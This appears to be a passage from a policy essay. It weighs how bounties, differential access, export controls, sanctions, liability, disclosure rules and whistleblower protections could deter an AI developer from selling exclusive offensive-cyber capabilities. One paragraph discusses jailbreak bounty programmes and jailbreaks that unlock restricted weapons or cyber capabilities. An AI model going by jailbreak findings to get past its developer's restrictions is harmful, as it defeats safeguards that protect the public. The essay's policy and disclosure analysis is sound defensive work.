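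The gap also varies by product. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares Crowdfense's offers with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organisers report the flaws to the software's makers. Crowdfense offers about 20 to 40 times as much for phone exploits, but only about 2 to 5 times as much for home routers. TrendAI runs the contest, so it has an interest in the comparison. If the figures are right, an extra $25,000 could match Crowdfense's price for some router flaws, but matching its price for an iPhone exploit chain would take millions.

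A seller might accept less from a software maker because the sale is lawful, public and safe. Apple now confirms some rewards as soon as it verifies the attack, without waiting for a fix, while brokers often pay in stages. But a broker can respond by raising its offer. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's owner told TechCrunch that rival brokers probably paid more than their published prices.

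Bounties are much less effective against the sale of a whole model. Google paid researchers $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, according to TechRadar, about a sixth of what the sole buyer in the illustration would pay in a year. A bounty also covers only one flaw at a time, so the developer could collect it and still sell an attacker access to the model to find more. Software makers would do better to pay the developer for defensive access to the model, as some did after the first months of Glasswing. But they may offer too little, because their customers bear much of the damage from an attack.

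Automated reports can also overwhelm a bounty programme. Google paused most of one programme, which paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, until 2027 after a rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google has also cut rewards for Android and Chrome flaws that AI finds easily and raised them for harder ones. This directs money to the flaws brokers pay most for, but it leaves less reason to report ordinary flaws, which criminals can also use. Apple builds hidden "flags" into its software that a researcher can capture to prove an attack works, which makes invalid reports easier to reject.

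AI developers also need to offer bounties, because a jailbreak can give an attacker a capability that the developer has restricted. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons forbid researchers from publishing their findings without permission. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay researchers, but lets them publish in coordination with the company and warn other developers. A researcher who wants both payment and the freedom to warn others therefore has no obvious programme to report to, and may be drawn to a black-market buyer who can pay.

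### Differential access

Giving defenders a capability first reduces the number of attackers who have it and speeds up repairs, which lowers what an attacker would pay. It also gives the developer customers it could lose by selling to an attacker. If approved defenders pay $60 million a year and would all leave over such a sale, the $100 million exclusive sale would net the developer only $40 million a year.

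A developer can organise differential access in several ways:

- It can give many start-ups and security vendors early access and financial help to build protection for power, water and other critical systems.
- It can let a large number of vetted researchers use the model to write exploits, while monitoring what they do.
- It can supply a small group of companies whose software or security services protect many others.
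- It, or a government, can keep the model and use it to test other organisations' systems for them.

The first method suits capabilities that would do little harm if misused, and the last suits the most dangerous ones. Testing as a service gives the fewest people access to the capability, so it should carry the lowest risk of leaks. But whoever runs the service becomes the capability's sole user, with much of the power that a sole buyer would have. A government agency running the service could also keep the flaws it found secret and use them for spying.

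If a developer chooses which defenders get a powerful model by skill alone, it leaves out those who most need help. A small hospital may lack the staff to run one safely, so the developer could supply the model to the security firm that protects fifty such hospitals. If nobody defending these hospitals has the model, they become easier targets as attackers get models only slightly behind the best.

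Patching fell far behind the discovery of vulnerabilities in 2026, so developers and governments may need to pay for patches as well as access. When Google announced its pause, it pointed researchers to a separate programme that rewards patches.

### Export licences

A licence requirement blocks or delays a developer's sales to foreign buyers. That lowers the revenue from an exclusive sale abroad, but it can also leave the home government as the only lawful buyer, which could then pay less and keep the capability to itself.

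In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added intrusion software to their lists. Happe and colleagues describe how the controls hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing details of flaws across borders and running international bug bounties. After protests from researchers and large software firms, the United States declined to adopt the original version, and members narrowed it in 2017. The US rules that took effect in 2022 include a broad exception for security work, with tighter limits on sales to some governments.

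These controls fit a purpose-built hacking tool better than a general AI model. The lists cover software specially designed to create, control or deliver intrusion software, but most of a general model's uses have nothing to do with hacking. The US government took a broader approach in its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for defenders as well as attackers. Requiring a licence based on who the buyer is, such as for any sale of exploit development to a foreign intelligence service, would affect far fewer users. A developer could still evade this requirement by selling through a company whose owner it hadn't checked.

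### Sanctions on brokers

Sanctions reduce what a buyer's offer is worth to the seller. If a buyer offers $100 million but the seller thinks there is a 40% chance that a bank will freeze the payment, the offer's expected value is $60 million. The buyer would have to offer about $167 million to make up for the risk.

The US sanctions on the broker Operation Zero also block any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties, according to Baker McKenzie. The entry published by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, also warns of *secondary sanctions*, which can penalise foreigners who deal with the broker even if they have no other connection to the United States. The Treasury objected partly to how the firm did business. It said Operation Zero had withheld flaws from software makers, marketed exploits to customers outside NATO and sought foreign intelligence agencies as buyers, according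 to MeriTalk.

These measures came after the stolen tools had changed hands, and a broker is easy to replace. Advance Security Solutions, another exploit broker on the list, was founded only in 2025 and had addresses in Dubai and Tashkent. Sanctions probably work best against a broker that relies on dollars and a recognized name, and worst against a state agency that can pay through a new company.

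### The Pall Mall Process

The Pall Mall Process tries to change how governments buy hacking tools. Britain and France began it in 2024, and it covers finding flaws, developing exploits and hacking as a service, according to techUK (2025). An AI developer that sold any of these would be within its scope. If governments refused to buy from irresponsible sellers, those sellers would have fewer customers and get lower prices.

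But the 2025 code of practice for states is "voluntary and non-binding", in the UK government's words. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports that 27 countries have signed it, while British intelligence estimates that about 100 have bought commercial hacking tools. Even if every signatory kept to the code, a seller could still supply dozens of other governments.

Signing seems to have changed little so far. A study described in Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) found little evidence that any signatory now handles these tools differently. Spyware firms still operated or had infrastructure in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. The study's publisher represents technology companies, whose products such firms often attack. Outsiders would also have trouble seeing a slow effect on secret purchases.

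Britain and France are helping to develop guidelines for the intrusion industry, according to the UK government. The Record notes criticism that the companies taking part aren't the ones causing concern. Alexandra Paulus, a German researcher who attended a conference on the process, said the same rules wouldn't suit both spyware vendors and exploit brokers. The guidelines would matter more to an AI developer if governments made them a condition of public contracts, because the developer would then lose sales by breaking them.

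### Liability

If victims can sue the developer, part of the damage becomes a cost of the sale. The deterrent is weak when victims can't trace the attack to the developer. In the illustration where a rival catches up after seven months, an exclusive sale brings in $115 million over two years. If victims have a 10% chance of identifying the developer and winning, the award would have to exceed $1.15 billion to make the sale unprofitable.

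A court may also struggle to find that the developer caused the harm, because somebody else chose the target. Suppliers of finished exploits face clearer criminal risks. In Britain, supplying a tool believing it is likely to be used for a computer crime is itself an offence. EU members must criminalise the intentional sale of tools made mainly for such crimes, and US prosecutors can charge a seller with conspiracy or aiding the attack. These laws have much less effect on a sale to the developer's own government, whose agencies can often hack lawfully.

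From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules will let people claim compensation for injury, property damage or lost data caused by defective software without proving that its maker was careless. But a capability that works as its buyer intended may not count as defective. An EU proposal on AI liability might have helped victims of careless developers, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

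Liability can also discourage a company from learning about its risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that records of a model's dangers could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer might then avoid testing what its customer could do. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making it easier to sue a developer that failed to test than one that tested and acted on the results.

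Companies are also trying to shape these rules. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from leading AI models, but it later withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill throughout. Such a limit would mostly shield developers from liability for the rare, very large losses that a dangerous sale might cause, which are the losses a deterrent most needs to cover.

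### Competition law

Competition law can change the number of buyers, usually by opening supply to more of them. This is useful if a developer gives one bank or security firm defensive access and denies it to that firm's competitors, but it would be harmful if a court treated two hostile agencies as customers with an equal right to buy.

An exclusive contract with a spy agency would probably fall outside these rules anyway. EU law on restrictive agreements applies to organisations acting as businesses, and the EU's highest court held in 2006 that a public body isn't acting as one when it buys goods for a non-commercial purpose. British law takes a similar approach. In the United States, the federal government generally can't be sued under competition law, although its suppliers sometimes can.

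Private deals lose their automatic exemption under EU and British law when the developer's market share exceeds 30%, and a developer with a large lead might have well over that share of the market for advanced cyber models. Regulators would still have to define that market and show that the deal harmed competition. If the lead lasted seven months, the exclusivity could end before they finished.

### Disclosure and outside assessors

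Disclosure raises the chance that customers, regulators and victims will learn about a sale. American public companies must file important contracts made outside their ordinary business, but a developer earning $50 billion a year could reasonably decide that a $115 million contract was too small to report. A rule based on danger rather than size would work better. It could require developers to report to a regulator any contract that lets a customer develop exploits without the usual safeguards, or that limits whom else the developer may supply.

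The regulator could keep the details secret, so that disclosure wouldn't reveal which systems an agency was attacking. Intermediaries are harder to cover. The Atlantic Council calls the secrecy around brokers and resellers a gap in current policy, because much of the trade goes through them. A developer might truthfully report a sale to a small reseller without knowing who the final user was. The rule should therefore require the seller to identify the final user before selling.

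An outside assessor with access to a developer's customer list, contracts and computing records could check whether that report was complete. But the assessor could also make exclusivity more valuable by certifying to the buyer that there is no second customer, which makes the seller's promise more credible and raises the price. An assessor who reports to a regulator and isn't paid to reassure the buyer makes exclusivity less valuable.

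Outsiders currently have uneven access. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they'll act. This testing examines models rather than customers, so it might miss a dangerous sale. Assessors need the right to see contracts and to report a serious concern without the developer's permission.

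### Staff refusal and whistleblower protection

Employees can refuse to work on a secret sale or expose it, but only if they know about it. Either response makes the sale less attractive to a company, especially one whose skilled staff can easily find other jobs. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's disputed "countries plan", which executives reportedly dropped after staff objected.

Legal protection matters most for people who can't afford to resign. US securities law protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which might include hiding a sale that puts the whole business at risk. A separate federal law lets workers reveal trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. California's law on leading AI models, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff whose job is to manage critical safety risks if they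 report a serious danger to the public. It may not cover an engineer or salesperson who learned of the deal by accident.

Whistleblower protection has wider gaps for secret government work. British workers lose their protection if making the report is a crime, and revealing official secrets often is. EU countries can exclude classified information from their whistleblowing rules. An official or inspector cleared to receive secret information is therefore more useful to these workers than a right to speak to the press. The reporting channel also has to bypass managers who might be involved, since at Trenchant the thief oversaw the investigation into his own thefts.

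### A choice for two developers

Suppose a foreign agency offers two developers the same two-year, $115 million exclusive contract. One is a public company with $50 billion in yearly revenue and many customers. The other is a small offensive-AI firm whose only client, its home government, pays it $50 million a year. If the sale becomes public, the large company loses 5% of its revenue for a year, and the small firm loses its client for the full two years. These numbers are invented, and the table counts lost revenue in full.

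| | Large public company | Small offensive-AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the sale becomes public | $2,500m | $100m |
| Expected gain if the chance of exposure is 2% | $65m | $113m |
| Expected gain if the chance of exposure is 6% | –$35m | $109m |
| Gain if exposure is certain | –$2,385m | $15m |

For the large company, raising the chance of exposure by four percentage points turns a profitable sale into a losing one. The best measures for this company are therefore a duty to report dangerous contracts, assessors who can check the customer list, and protection for staff who speak up. A $20 million fine would matter much less, because the company would still gain $45 million even if it were sure to pay.

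The small firm would make the sale even if everyone were certain to find out, so deterring it requires a penalty that takes the money away. Suppose an export licence is required, investigators have a 50% chance of catching an unlicensed sale, and a court then confiscates the $115 million. After also counting the loss of its client, the firm's expected gain falls to $7.5 million, and adding a fine of more than $15 million to the confiscation would make the sale unprofitable on average. A firm with few assets might be unable to pay the fine, so the threat of prison for its managers may deter it more.

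Existing laws also tend to fit one company better than the other. California's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for national security, so both would probably miss the small firm. Export controls on purpose-built hacking tools fit the small firm's product well but the large company's general model poorly.

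The agency that buys from the small firm has the most direct control. It can pay monthly, inspect the firm's computers and require the firm to get its consent before selling to anyone else. These terms protect the agency's exclusivity but don't get flaws repaired. Suppose the contract instead let the firm supply defenders, who would pay it $20 million a year, and the agency cut its own payment from $50 million to $35 million because some flaws would be patched. The firm would earn $55 million, $5 million more than before, and depend less on one buyer. The agency would lose some of its access, so it is unlikely to offer such terms unless legislators or the officials who control its budget require them.
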